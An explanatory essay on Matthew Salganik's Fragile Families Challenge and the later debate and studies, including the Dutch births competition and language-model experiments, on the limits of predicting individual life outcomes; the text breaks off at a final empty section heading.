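# The debate over Matthew Salganik's claims about predicting life outcomes

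## The Fragile Families Challenge and what its authors concluded

Matthew Salganik is a sociologist at Princeton University who uses large datasets and methods from computer science. In 2017, he and his colleagues Ian Lundberg, Alexander Kindel and Sara McLanahan ran the Fragile Families Challenge, an open competition to predict how a group of American teenagers and their families were faring. None of the 160 teams that submitted valid predictions came close to accuracy.

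*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reported the results and gave three reasons for studying how predictable lives are. Accurate predictions could help direct assistance to children at risk. How well a person's past predicts their future also indicates how rigid a society is. And trying to predict better may lead researchers to new theories and methods. The question was also a practical one, since some courts and child welfare agencies were already using predictive models to inform decisions about people.

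### How the competition worked

The data came from the Future of Families study, a survey of children born in large US cities around 2000, with an unusually high share born to unmarried parents. The study was called Fragile Families until 2023, which is why the competition has that name. Its staff collected data when each child was born and again at about ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They interviewed mothers and fathers, and later the children and their teachers. On home visits they tested vocabulary, measured height and weight, and noted the condition of the home and the neighbourhood. By early 2020 researchers had published more than 750 journal articles using the data.

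When the organisers began planning, the survey team had gathered the age-15 data but had not yet released it to outside researchers. This allowed the organisers to use the common task method, which is routine in machine learning but rare in sociology. In this method, an organiser sets one prediction task and gives every participant the same data. Participants may use any technique, and the organiser scores all the predictions by the same measure on holdout data, meaning cases whose outcomes the participants have never seen.

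Testing on holdout data guards against overfitting, in which a model fits the quirks of the cases it learned from and then fails on new ones. Some submissions fitted their training families almost perfectly and then scored close to zero on the holdout families. Because many teams took part, the hundreds of failures are also harder to explain by one researcher's lack of skill. Salganik made this point in *Prediction, Machine Learning, and Individual Lives* (Salganik, Maffeo and Rudin, 2020), an interview for the *Harvard Data Science Review*, when he discussed why he had not simply attempted the predictions himself. He said that if he had tried and failed, people could have concluded that he was not very good at machine learning or had missed the right technique.

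Participants received a background file with 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age 9. The organisers left out genetic and geographic information for privacy reasons. About 73 percent of the file's cells were empty, some because a family had missed an interview and many others because the questionnaire had skipped a question that did not apply.

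The organisers then divided the families at random within closely matched groups. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), a follow-up based on interviews with some of the families, reports that half of the families, 2,121, formed the training set, for which participants could see the outcomes at age 15. Another 530 were used for a public leaderboard, which showed teams how they were doing during the competition. The remaining 1,591 were the holdout families. Not every family had answered every question at age 15, so the usable numbers were smaller. For example, 1,165 training families had a figure for the teenager's grades.

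This arrangement made the task somewhat easier than true forecasting. Teams could learn from the age-15 outcomes of half the families and use them to predict outcomes for the other half, whose children had grown up in the same years. Someone making predictions when the children were 9 would have had no age-15 outcomes to learn from, and Salganik and his co-authors noted that this would be harder.

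The competition ran from 5 March to 1 August 2017. The organisers received 457 applications from researchers at various career stages, in fields from sociology to computer science. Each submission had to include predictions, code and a written account of the approach.

### What the teams could and could not predict

The organisers chose six outcomes from the 1,617 variables recorded at age 15. They wanted the outcomes to cover a mix of subjects, to include some about the child and some about the household or main caregiver, and to include both yes-or-no events and graded scales. Salganik said in the interview that the organisers did not pick the outcomes for being especially easy or hard to predict. All six are based on the families' own reports.

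To compare results across such different outcomes, the paper uses a score called R², calculated on the holdout families:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_{i}(y_i - \bar{y}_{\text{training}})^2}$$

Here *yᵢ* is what happened to family *i*, *ŷᵢ* is what the model predicted for it, and *ȳ* is the average outcome among the training families. The top of the fraction is the sum of the model's squared errors, and the bottom is the sum of the squared errors from predicting the training average for every family. A perfect model scores 1, a model that does no better than predicting the training average scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

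The table gives the best score any team reached on each outcome. The last column gives the equivalent reduction in typical error (root mean squared error) compared with predicting the average for everyone.

| Outcome at age 15 | What it records | Best R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material hardship | Household's answers to 11 questions about going without food, medical care, utilities and so on | 0.23 | 12% |
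| Grade point average (GPA) | Teenager's latest grades in four subjects | 0.19 | 10% |
| Grit | Teenager's answers to four questions about perseverance | 0.06 | 3% |
| Eviction | Whether the family lost its home over unpaid rent or mortgage | 0.05 | 3% |
| Job training | Whether the primary caregiver took part in job training | 0.05 | 3% |
| Layoff | Whether the primary caregiver lost a job to a layoff | 0.03 | 2% |

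The best R² scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 leaves 80 percent of the squared error in place. The typical error shrinks with the square root, and √0.8 is about 0.89, so it is only about 11 percent smaller than it would be if the model predicted the average for everyone. For grades, on a scale from 1 to 4, predicting the average for every teenager gave a typical error of about 0.65 points, and the winning model reduced it to about 0.59. If anything, the winning scores are slightly too high, because the organisers used the same holdout families to pick the best of the 160 submissions and to score it, though they judged the resulting bias to be small.

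The organisers also built a simple benchmark model for comparison, using linear regression, or logistic regression for the yes-or-no outcomes. It had four predictors, chosen by an expert on the subject: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education, all recorded at the birth, and the outcome itself or something close to it, measured at age 9. The best submissions, many of which used elaborate machine learning, could draw on nearly thirteen thousand variables but did only slightly better than the benchmark. Many other submissions did worse.

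The submissions also resembled one another, even though teams prepared the data differently and used methods ranging from plain regression to neural networks. For every outcome, the two most dissimilar submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. Because the submissions were so similar, combining them into one joint prediction did not substantially improve accuracy.

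There were children whose outcomes every team predicted well and others whose outcomes every team missed. The size of the error varied far more with the family than with the prediction method. The cases that every team missed tended to be far from the average, such as teenagers with very high or very low grades, or households that were evicted.

Some of this agreement follows from the scoring. When the data carry only a weak signal, models keep squared error low by predicting close to the average for everyone, so their predictions are similar and all miss the unusual cases. The agreement is therefore not separate proof that the outcomes were unpredictable, though it does make it unlikely that 160 teams all missed the right algorithm among the techniques in common use in 2017.

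### The claims in the 2020 paper

The central conclusion is a cautious one. The results, Salganik and colleagues wrote, "suggest practical limits to the predictability of life outcomes in some settings". They described the Challenge as evidence about a single setting: six particular outcomes, a particular set of variables from one survey, and one group of people. They expected predictability to vary with the outcome, with the time between the data and the event, with the source of the data and with the social group. Nowhere did they claim to have found a ceiling that no future model or dataset could pass. (On the first of those points there is now direct evidence from the same survey. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tried 484 outcomes and found a median R² of 0.03.)

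For social scientists the paper raised an awkward question. Hundreds of articles based on the survey had persuaded researchers that they understood how these families' lives unfolded, and yet the same data could not yield accurate predictions. Salganik and his co-authors offered three ways to reconcile the two, without choosing among them:

- If the ability to predict is the measure of understanding, then researchers understand child development and the life course rather poorly.
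- Prediction may be the wrong measure. Researchers can learn a good deal by describing a pattern or establishing a cause, as when they document the gap in wealth between Black and white Americans without being able to say how rich any one person will be.
- Existing knowledge may be correct but incomplete, because it lacks a theory of why good data should still leave individual outcomes hard to predict. Students of the weather and the stock market have theories of that kind.

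The paper addressed governments in stronger terms, saying that policymakers who use predictive models in criminal justice or child protection "should be concerned by these results". But it recommended a set of checks before adopting a complex model. These were whether the accuracy policymakers can achieve is good enough for the intended use, whether the model beats a simple one or human experts in their own setting, and whether any gain is worth the extra cost of building, testing and understanding it.

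The authors added that officials should ideally run these checks on the administrative records their agencies use, since those records probably differ from survey data in important ways. Legal and privacy rules make the records hard for researchers to obtain. The Challenge did not test any tool used by a court or agency, and none of its six outcomes was a crime or a case of child abuse. It gave policymakers a reason to demand evidence about their own tools, but it did not show that those tools fail.

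### Salganik's own reading, and the headlines

Salganik said in the interview, which appeared four months after the paper, that he was "really, really surprised" by the result. He had expected modern methods and such an extensive dataset to produce good predictions, and he admitted that he must have thought machine learning "was somehow magic". When he gave talks on the Challenge, he asked audiences to guess the results before he showed them, and data scientists usually guessed higher than social scientists. Policymakers often had very high expectations too.

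When asked whether the size of the dataset had held the models back, he said that more variables did not seem promising. Going from four to 13,000 had brought only a small gain, so he doubted that there was "some magical 13,001st variable" that would make a large difference, and he was not sure that another 13,000 would either. He had no firm view on whether more families would help, and said "who knows?" about having a million times more. He recalled telling McLanahan, who had led the survey since the 1990s, that the Challenge involved only 4,000 families. She replied that it was 4,000 *families*, each of which her team had kept in touch with for years.

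The two answers are harder to separate than they seem in the interview. A model trained on the grades of about 1,200 teenagers has little chance of identifying which of 13,000 variables matter and how they combine. The small gain over the benchmark could therefore be due to a shortage of families as much as to a lack of information in the variables. It is also weak evidence about other kinds of data, such as the genetic and geographic information that the organisers had removed.

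Because the submissions were so alike, Salganik speculated that no method would do substantially better on this task with these data, though he said he would be happy to see someone prove otherwise. He had also hoped that the competition would turn up neglected variables with surprising predictive power, but none had clearly emerged. The complexity of the models troubled him as well. One team had produced the winning models for grades, grit and layoffs, and he thought it "basically impossible" to understand its approach from its own paper. In many cases he and a colleague could not reproduce participants' published results even with the original code and data. He advised governments to use their buying power, for instance by purchasing only systems that had gone through a fairness audit or a common-task evaluation.

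Some of the press coverage went well beyond this. The Next Web's *AI can't predict a child's future success, no matter how much data* (2020) turned a finding about one dataset into a claim about all possible datasets, and compared artificial intelligence to "psychics and headless chickens". The Challenge could not support that headline, because every team worked with the same few thousand families and the amount of data never varied. Salganik declined to commit himself on whether a far larger sample would improve the predictions. MIT Technology Review's headline, that AI failed "even with a ton of data", was closer to what happened.

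Other outlets misread the scores. VentureBeat, which quoted the recommendations to policymakers at length, reported the R² of 0.23 for material hardship as "23% accuracy". Wells wrote in *Can AI accurately predict the rest of your life?*, published by Inverse, that the models were accurate 20 percent of the time for hardship and grades and 5 percent of the time for the rest, and called the outcome a "surprising win for free will". R² is not the share of predictions that are correct. For example, roughly 6 percent of the holdout families had been evicted, so a model that predicted "no eviction" for every family would be right about 94 percent of the time but would have an R² slightly below zero.

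The organisers had made no such claim about free will. In Princeton SPIA's announcement, *Projecting the Outcomes of People's Lives with AI Isn't So Simple* (2020), McLanahan said the predictions were poor either because luck plays a major role in people's lives or because social scientists' theories "are missing some important variables". She said it was too early to know which.

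## Missing information or a lasting limit: how to read the result

A better survey could help distinguish between McLanahan's two explanations, luck and missing variables. It should yield better predictions if the original survey failed to record something important, but not if luck decides much of what happens to a child between the ages of 9 and 15. The Challenge could not distinguish between them by itself, because both appear in the results as error that no team managed to remove.

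### The case that the data fell short

Filiz Garip, a sociologist then at Cornell University, wrote *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us* (2020), a commentary published alongside the paper. Garip noted that the errors depended much more on the family than on the method, and asked whether surveys miss things that are essential to some families. Survey designers ask about what current theories treat as important, so what those theories overlook is also missing from the data. The error pattern only modestly supports this idea, since a weak signal would be enough to produce the same pattern.

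Garip also suspected that the sample was too small. Four thousand families is a respectable number for a social survey, but perhaps too few for machine learning "to truly shine", and she called for tests on larger datasets. She thought the failure could be attributed to the limitations of the data for now, but she left open the possibility that lives are too idiosyncratic to predict well and that accuracy has a ceiling.

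When Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, interviewed Salganik in 2020, she said that complicated models do well on images because image data have a particular structure, which the survey data probably lack. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels are related, and an edge or an eye looks much the same wherever it appears, so a neural network can build up from small patterns to large ones. The columns of a survey are not arranged this way. Rudin therefore expected some machine learning researchers to find the result unsurprising. Her point helps to explain why elaborate models barely beat a regression with four predictors, but not why the regression also predicted poorly.

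Salganik still found it hard to believe that everything the survey had recorded since birth added so little information to those four predictors. Some information may have been lost before any algorithm ran. Social scientists in the Challenge tended to add variables one at a time and prepare each by hand. Many data scientists wanted to start with all 13,000, but preparing them all proved very hard. Some asked the organisers for a list of the variables whose numerical codes stand for unordered categories, such as race, which none of the hundreds of social scientists who had used the data had ever requested.

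### Splitting the error in two

Salganik returned to the question with the sociologists Ian Lundberg, Kathryn Edin and others. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) combined a standard statistical method with interviews of families from the survey.

The statistics start from people who are "observationally identical", meaning that they have the same value on every variable in the data. A model has no way to tell such people apart and must give them all the same prediction. If the aim is to keep squared error low, the best prediction is the average outcome of the group. A prediction can therefore go wrong because the person differs from the group's average, or because the model has misjudged that average. Averaged over everyone, the two parts add up exactly:

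$$\underbrace{E\big[(Y-\hat f_S(X))^2\big]}_{\text{expected squared error}} = \underbrace{E\big[V(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{E\big[(\hat f_S(X)-E(Y\mid X))^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

Here *Y* is a person's outcome, *X* is everything the data record about that person, and *f̂ₛ(X)* is the prediction of a model trained on the sample *S*. *E(Y | X)* is the true average outcome among people with the same recorded values, and *V(Y | X)* is the variance of their outcomes. The formula comes from adding and subtracting *E(Y | X)* inside the square and multiplying out. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a group's average outcome average to zero within the group.

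Suppose a group consists of three children with identical records, whose grades turn out to be 2, 3 and 4. Their average is 3 and the variance is about 0.67. A model that predicts 2.5 for all three misses the average by half a point, which adds a learning error of 0.25 and brings the mean squared error to about 0.92. A perfect model would predict 3 for all three and still have a mean squared error of about 0.67.

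"More data" is an ambiguous remedy because it can mean more information about each person or a larger sample. Garip's complaints about missing information and sample size concern different terms of the formula, and fixing one problem can make the other worse.

| Change | Irreducible error | Learning error |
|---|---|---|
| More families | Stays the same | Falls |
| More variables on each family | Falls | May rise |
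| More of both | May fall | May rise if the new families are too few for the new variables |
| A better algorithm | Stays the same | Falls |

Learning error may rise with the number of variables because the possible combinations multiply. Even if each of the Challenge's 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Expert knowledge can narrow the search, but not enough. Lundberg and colleagues imagined an expert who cuts the list to 1,000 variables and allows only simple effects and interactions between pairs. The model would still have 500,500 coefficients to estimate, and the training data included grades for fewer than 1,200 families.

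### What the interviews found

The interviews covered one of the six outcomes, the teenagers' grades. According to the working-paper version of the study, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, the researchers began with holdout families in three cities and sorted each city's children into thirds by the grades that the winning model had predicted. From each third they took the child who had most exceeded the prediction, the child who had fallen furthest below it, and three others drawn at random, one each from the low, middle and high ranges of the remaining errors. That made 15 families per city and 45 in all. Seven did not take part and the team replaced two of them, which left 40.

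Sixteen researchers, working in pairs, conducted 114 interviews with 73 people, mostly the young adults and the people who had raised them. The lead interviewer did not know the child's grades at age 15 or how far off the prediction was, and so could not steer the conversation towards an explanation. The second interviewer, who knew both, asked follow-up questions at the end.

From these life histories the team identified three sources of irreducible error, and said that there may be others.

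Bella (a pseudonym, like the other names) had a settled early childhood with two employed parents. After the age-9 survey, where the model's data ended, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella struggled at school and eventually dropped out. The winning model had predicted a grade average of 3.06, but her actual average was 1.50 (Salganik and Edin, 2024, *The unpredictability of life outcomes*, a presentation to a federal advisory council).

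The survey could have recorded some of the information it missed, such as the help Lola got from her grandparents and a neighbour. When Lola was small, her mother was involved in illegal activities. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. Her grandparents provided health insurance and an address in a better school's catchment area, and later converted their basement so that she and her mother could move in. The model predicted a grade point average of 3.04, and Lola's was 3.75.

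The survey recorded some things too coarsely. At age 9, Hennessey was asked how close she felt to her mother and chose the lowest of four options, "not very close". In the interview, she described physical fights and said her mother had sometimes put her out of the house or called the police. Her survey answer gave the model no way to distinguish her from other children who chose the same option. The model predicted a GPA of 2.71, but her actual GPA was 1.25.

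The most telling result for Garip's question is that the researchers found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. The survey had missed things that mattered to particular families, but these differed from family to family. One young man, for example, had benefited from a landlord who built a gym in the family's basement so that he could pursue his interest in fitness. A survey could ask every family about its landlord, but the answer would matter for very few of them, and the model would have one more variable to learn from the same number of cases.

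These stories illustrate how predictions fail, but not how often each kind of failure occurs. The team deliberately over-sampled the largest prediction errors, and 40 families are too few for reliable percentages. An interview also cannot establish that an event caused a child's grades. Other children lose a parent and keep their grades up, and the researchers wrote only that such events "may have caused" the surprising outcomes.

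The formula divides prediction error into irreducible error and learning error, but the study did not estimate how much of each made up the winning model's error on grades. A much larger sample of families could improve the predictions a good deal if most of the error is learning error, but would help little if most of it is irreducible.

The researchers expected low predictability to be the norm for life outcomes predicted from long-running surveys, though they labelled this forecast as speculation. They expected exceptions for outcomes that closely follow their own past values and for predictions over very short periods, such as a day. They left it to future tests to show whether the same would hold for the much larger files that governments and companies have. In Nautilus' *The Unpredictability of Life* (2024), Lundberg said that people should not assume all outcomes will become predictable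 as computing power grows. The magazine went further, writing of "a fundamental limit on our ability to foretell the complexities of life", which the study had not established.

### How much is chance?

Duncan Watts, a computational social scientist who later co-authored the 2020 paper, had already taken a stronger position. He was at Microsoft Research in 2018 when NPR's *Invisibilia* asked him about the Challenge's early results. They did not surprise him, because he had run many prediction studies and kept finding that "when you're talking about individual outcomes, there's a lot of randomness". People resist that answer, he said, because a predictable world feels safer. Some circumstances help or harm children on average, but in his view they do not settle what will happen to any one child.

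Watts's view is a claim about the world, whereas irreducible error in the formula describes a particular set of data. A long record of weak predictions makes his view plausible but cannot confirm it, because an unrecorded cause leaves the same error as a chance event. For example, the death of Bella's father looks like pure chance to anyone who has only the survey, but his doctor might have had reason to expect it.

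### Irreducible relative to what?

Jiani Yan and Charles Rahal, who study prediction at the University of Oxford, built an objection on this distinction. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, which *Nature Computational Science* published in March 2025, argued that the word "irreducible" means nothing until one specifies the information available. They separated "epistemic" error, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could in principle disappear, from "aleatoric" error, which is randomness that no model could ever capture. For one person, the gap between the true outcome and the prediction is then:

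$$y - \hat y = \underbrace{[f^*(x) - f(x\mid y)]}_{\text{imperfect model}} + \underbrace{[f(x\mid y) - f(x\mid y_{o})]}_{\text{imperfect outcome data}} + \underbrace{[f(x\mid y_{o}) - f(x_{o}\mid y_{o})]}_{\text{imperfect predictors}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

In this formula, *x* is the ideal set of predictors and *y* is the outcome, both measured perfectly. The subscript *o* marks the versions that researchers observe. *f\** is the true relationship between predictors and outcome, and *f* is a model trained on the outcome data shown after the bar. The first three terms are epistemic.

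Nobody can observe the ideal predictors or the true relationship, so nobody can tell how much of today's error is *ε*. No study can therefore show that an outcome is inherently unpredictable. Yan and Rahal cited the work of Lundberg and colleagues as an example. In their view, that study shows that grades are hard to predict with the information we can measure now, and life trajectories "may be trivial to predict in the future". They worried that careless wording would convince people that better predictions could never support helpful policies.

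This criticism does not apply to the 2024 study's definition. Lundberg and colleagues defined irreducible error as the variance that remains given a stated set of variables. They wrote that changing the task can reduce it, and that adding variables would make it smaller. Two of their three sources of this error, missing variables and coarse ones, are epistemic in Yan and Rahal's sense. Even the loss of Bella's father, which a prediction made when she was 9 could not take into account, could be included in one made when she was 14.

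The objection applies more strongly to the vocabulary. Most readers will take "irreducible" to mean that nothing can be done, and Lundberg encouraged that reading when he told Nautilus that no computational method could improve a prediction upset by something like a parent's death. He was right by definition if the variables are fixed. But medical records might have shown that a father was at risk, and using them could have changed the prediction in advance. The objection applies even more strongly to Watts's remark about randomness, because it concerns the quantity that Yan and Rahal say nobody can measure.

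How researchers measure an outcome can also affect how predictable it is. One of the interviewed teenagers, Charles, attended an online school and normally worked in the dining room, where his parents could watch him. During the one term that the survey asked about, he studied in the basement and often played video games. His grade average was 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15. His mother ended the arrangement and, by his account, he got As in his later years of school. Lundberg and colleagues treated the move to the basement as an intervening event. One could equally say that a single term's grades were a poor measure of how Charles did at school, and that an average over several years would have been easier to predict.

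The argument also weakens the case for Yan and Rahal's optimism, because if nobody can know how much error is aleatoric, nobody can know that lives will become easy to predict. They accepted that the random part of the error may be large and that some useful data may be impossible to collect. They also agreed that predictability depends on the question. For example, a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections from now. In the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science's announcement of the article, Rahal said that perfect accuracy "may never be achievable".

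The limit on prediction from all possible information is unknowable, as they say, but researchers can try to estimate the limit for a given set of variables if they have enough cases, as happened in a later competition on births in the Netherlands. An official who must decide using the records on file needs to know the limit for those records.

### What it would take to infer a general limit

*The Benchmarking Epistemology*, by the philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025; final version August 2026), examines what else would have to be true for the Challenge's scores to support a general conclusion. Its method comes from educational testing. A pupil's mark shows how the pupil did on one test, and treating it as a measure of ability requires further assumptions, which need their own evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare these assumptions to the spans of a bridge, because the failure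 of one can bring down the whole inference.

They applied this to the strongest reading of the Challenge, that its best scores mark the upper limit of accuracy in predicting life outcomes in general. The table lists the steps this reading requires and how well each is supported.

| Step | What must be true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| From the holdout families to similar families | The holdout data are independent of the models, random and numerous enough | Well supported |
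| To other outcomes and datasets | Scores elsewhere are similar | Mixed, since some outcomes are much more predictable |
| To life outcomes as a whole | The six outcomes and these families represent the whole category | Fragile, since life outcomes vary widely and the families were poorer than average |
| To the best achievable accuracy | The models are diverse and the sample is large enough to approach the best possible model; no important variables are missing and the outcome is well measured | Diverse models, but too few families for so many variables, and evidence of missing and coarse variables |

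On the step to other outcomes, Freiesleben and Zezulka cited low accuracy in predicting reoffending and long-term unemployment, but also Zheng and Cheng's R² of 0.53 for the hourly wages of people in their forties. The last step, to the claim that the Challenge reached the limit of what anyone could predict, is the weakest. Part of the evidence against it comes from the same study that gave reasons to expect unpredictability. The study's interviews with the 40 families showed that the survey had missed or imprecisely recorded things that mattered.

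Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that many life outcomes can be predicted better than chance, but that with the data typically available, overall accuracy is "very likely to be low", particularly for young and marginalised groups. They also conclude that simple models with a few variables are often competitive with complex ones.

Salganik and colleagues limited their claim to "some settings", so they never held the strong reading that the philosophers rejected. The philosophers' narrower conclusion still goes further than the 2020 paper, because it covers the data typically available for life outcomes in general. Evidence for the additional scope has to come from other studies. The claim about young and marginalised people also needs evidence from other studies, because the Challenge followed a single group of disadvantaged families and had no older or better-off group for comparison.

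## Tests with more data, newer models and other outcomes

Garip had called for tests on larger datasets. The Challenge's closest successor, a Dutch competition held in 2024, was such a test. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Births are difficult to predict*. Salganik is a co-author, as are Yan and Rahal, who had argued that the limits to prediction are unknowable.

### A competition to predict births

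The task was to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child, by birth or adoption, between 2021 and 2023, using information from 2020 or earlier. Births suit such a test because records of them contain few errors and because researchers can use medical studies of conception to estimate how much of the outcome is due to chance.

Participants worked with a survey called the LISS panel, and a smaller group also used government registers. The LISS panel has followed a representative sample of Dutch households since 2007. It had more than 30,000 variables, including health, personality, values and plans for children. But many panel members had dropped out, and the organisers knew the outcome for only 1,382 people, 987 in the training data and 395 in the holdout data. The registers covered 5.9 million people, about 4 million of them for training. They recorded incomes, jobs,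 education and addresses, and linked people to their relatives, neighbours, colleagues and classmates. They had no data on what people wanted or planned, and the organisers left out medical records. Forty-one teams, with 147 researchers in total, produced 69 valid survey models, and 12 teams produced 11 register models.

The organisers ranked the models by F1, which combines two simpler scores. Precision is the share of people predicted to have a child who did have one. Recall is the share of people who had a child whom the model identified. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either of them is low:

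$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The best register model reached an F1 of 0.59 and the best survey model 0.76. Emily Cantrell of Princeton and Hanzhang Ren of Stanford built both, according to the winners' announcement by Sivak and Stulp. Of every 1,000 people in the register holdout data, about 150 had a child. The register model predicted that about 175 would, and 96 of them did. When the survey model predicted that someone would have a child, it was right 91 percent of the time, but it missed a third of the people who had one.

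Sivak and colleagues compared these models with two simple baselines. One used each person's age, gender, education and partnership status, whether they had children, and the age of the youngest. The other, possible only with the survey, used a single variable built from two questions about whether people expected to have a child and how soon.

| Model | F1 | Accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers: demographic baseline | 0.19 | 85% | 0.15 |
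| Registers: best model | 0.59 | 87% | 0.35 |
| Survey: demographic baseline | 0.25 | 75% | 0.01 |
| Survey: intentions baseline | 0.64 | 86% | 0.38 |
| Survey: best model | 0.76 | 91% | 0.53 |

The best models' F1 scores were three times those of the demographic baselines, but part of that gain comes from the choice of cut-off. The baselines predicted a child only when the estimated probability was above one half, which was rare, whereas the winning register model used a cut-off tuned to maximise F1. Predicting a child for everyone in the registers would give an F1 of 0.26, higher than the demographic baseline's 0.19. The gain is still large when measured by R², which does not use a cut-off. The survey model's R² of 0.53 is more than twice the best score in the Challenge.

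Much of the survey's advantage came from the questions about intentions. Only 38 percent of the submitted survey models beat the intentions baseline. The best model used 86 selected variables, and when Sivak and colleagues removed those on intentions and retrained it, its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The same change lowered the F1 of another team's model from 0.71 to 0.54, even though that model used all the other survey variables from 2017 to 2020. This supports Garip's suspicion that a dataset can lack something essential. Intentions are an unusual predictor, though, because people have some control over whether their plans come true. One of the intentions variable's nine categories was also for people already expecting a baby.

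### Whether more people would help

The F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.59 are not directly comparable, because 22 percent of people in the survey holdout data had a child, compared with 15 percent in the registers. When births are more common, a model that is equally good at distinguishing people who have a child from those who don't produces fewer false positives for each correct prediction of a birth, so its F1 is higher. The survey's percentage was high because people who reported a birth and then left the panel counted as having had a child, while those who left without reporting one had no known outcome.

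Sivak and colleagues used the registers to fill in missing outcomes for the survey's training cases, which lowered the best survey model's F1 to 0.68. When they also removed some parents from the holdout data so that parents made up 15 percent, as in the registers, it fell to 0.63, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.69. That interval includes the register model's 0.59. When they tested both models on the survey's holdout group, the survey model had a mean squared error of 0.09 and the register model 0.12. The survey model had an advantage because it was trained on members of the same panel. Still, training on 4 million register cases gave no better predictions than training on fewer than 2,000 survey cases that included questions about intentions.

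The researchers also retrained the best models on samples of increasing size. The register model improved little beyond about 100,000 people, and the survey model improved little beyond about 1,000. Sample size did matter up to a point, because the register model's F1 was only 0.50 when it was trained on as few people as the survey model. But the survey test stopped at 1,688 people, so it cannot show how well a model would predict with a panel of 100,000. Both models used only about a hundred hand-picked variables, and a model that had to search through thousands would need data on more people.

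A very large sample did help somewhat in one experiment. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model as an extra variable raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68. To find out why, the researchers limited the register model to variables that the survey also contained. Training this limited model on 50,000 or 500,000 people brought no improvement, but training it on 4 million raised the combined score to 0.65. The rest of the gain came from variables found only in the registers. The holdout data included fewer than 400 people, so such small differences are uncertain.

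### Transformers and language models

The publication of life2vec in 2023 had raised hopes for a better algorithm. The model was trained on Danish register data and treated each life as a sequence of events. It used a transformer, the type of neural network used in modern language models. In the Dutch competition, one team trained a similar model on about 19 million life sequences and reached an F1 of 0.57. The winning register model, a standard ensemble of decision trees with default settings, reached 0.59.

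Another team, which included Salganik, tried a language model in *The Book of Life approach* (Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). They argued that lives fit badly into the tables that conventional models need, which have one row per person and a fixed set of columns. In their example, James moves from Amsterdam to Leeuwarden, lives there alone for some months, and returns to live with Lisa, who has a history of her own. This takes a few sentences to write down but is hard to put into columns without losing information. The team wrote software that turns register entries into short plain-text biographies, or "books of life", and produced more than 100 million of them about 4 million people. They called the work a proof of concept with "limited evidence of effectiveness".

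The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, to predict births from these books. Llama also reached 0.57, but mainly because each book included a prediction from a decision-tree model. Without that prediction, it did worse in the team's own tests. Satish, Hafner and colleagues reported in a 2026 conference abstract, *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, that the books alone gave more accurate predictions than a simple demographic benchmark. They called the approach viable and left the question of how it might outperform conventional models to future research.

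The competition was a limited test of language models. Computing time was scarce, each book was only about three pages long, and the secure system that holds the registers has no internet access, so the team could use only a model that ran inside it. In October 2026, Cantrell and colleagues listed the full manuscript on the language model as still under review, along with a companion study of sample size, *More data, modest gains*.

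A German study found a clearer advantage for a language model. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the histories of about 65,000 people in a long-running household survey. They cut off each history at a random point and had the model predict the next event and the person's age when it happened. It predicted the type of event correctly 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 58.2 percent for the best conventional model. It predicted both the event and the age correctly 35.3 percent of the time, compared with 15.0 percent, so most of its advantage was in predicting timing.

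The German task was to predict which event comes next in a person's record, whereas the Dutch teams had to predict whether one particular event would happen within three years. Some events in a record follow others almost automatically, as the end of military service follows its start. Even in the German data, the language model predicted death in only 29.8 percent of the cases where it was the next event, though the best conventional model did so in only 10.3 percent.

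### Estimating the part played by chance

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how well anyone could have predicted the births. They simulated a population with the ages, partnerships and intentions of real women from the survey. Every simulated woman who had a partner and planned to have a child within three years tried continuously to conceive. Her chance of conceiving each month depended on her age and a randomly assigned level of fertility. Some pregnancies ended in miscarriage. Women without a partner or such a plan had children only if contraception failed.

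The researchers then trained a model on the simulated people's ages, partnerships and intentions. Only these factors and chance affected the simulated outcome, so the model's F1 is an estimate of the ceiling. If contraceptive failure accounts for 1 percent of births, the ceiling is 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If it accounts for 17 percent, the estimated share of all Dutch births that are unplanned, the figures are 0.86 and 0.88.

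The best register model is far below both ceilings. The survey model's 0.76 is closer to the lower ceiling, and their confidence intervals overlap slightly. To reach that ceiling without losing precision, the survey model would have to raise its recall from 66 to 83 percent. The teams raised recall by only 8 points over all the rounds of the competition.

Better data and methods may not close the whole gap, because the simulation leaves out many kinds of chance. Its simulated people never separate, meet someone new or change their minds. Sivak and colleagues therefore think the true ceiling is probably lower than the simulated one. However, one assumption could make the simulated ceiling too low. The simulation treats all differences in fertility and miscarriage among people of the same age as chance, although genetic or medical data might predict some of them. Sivak and colleagues accepted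 Yan and Rahal's point that this variation may not be truly random, but argued that much of it is likely to be unpredictable in practice, since predicting it would require data on single menstrual cycles and individual cells.

### Hundreds of outcomes from the original survey

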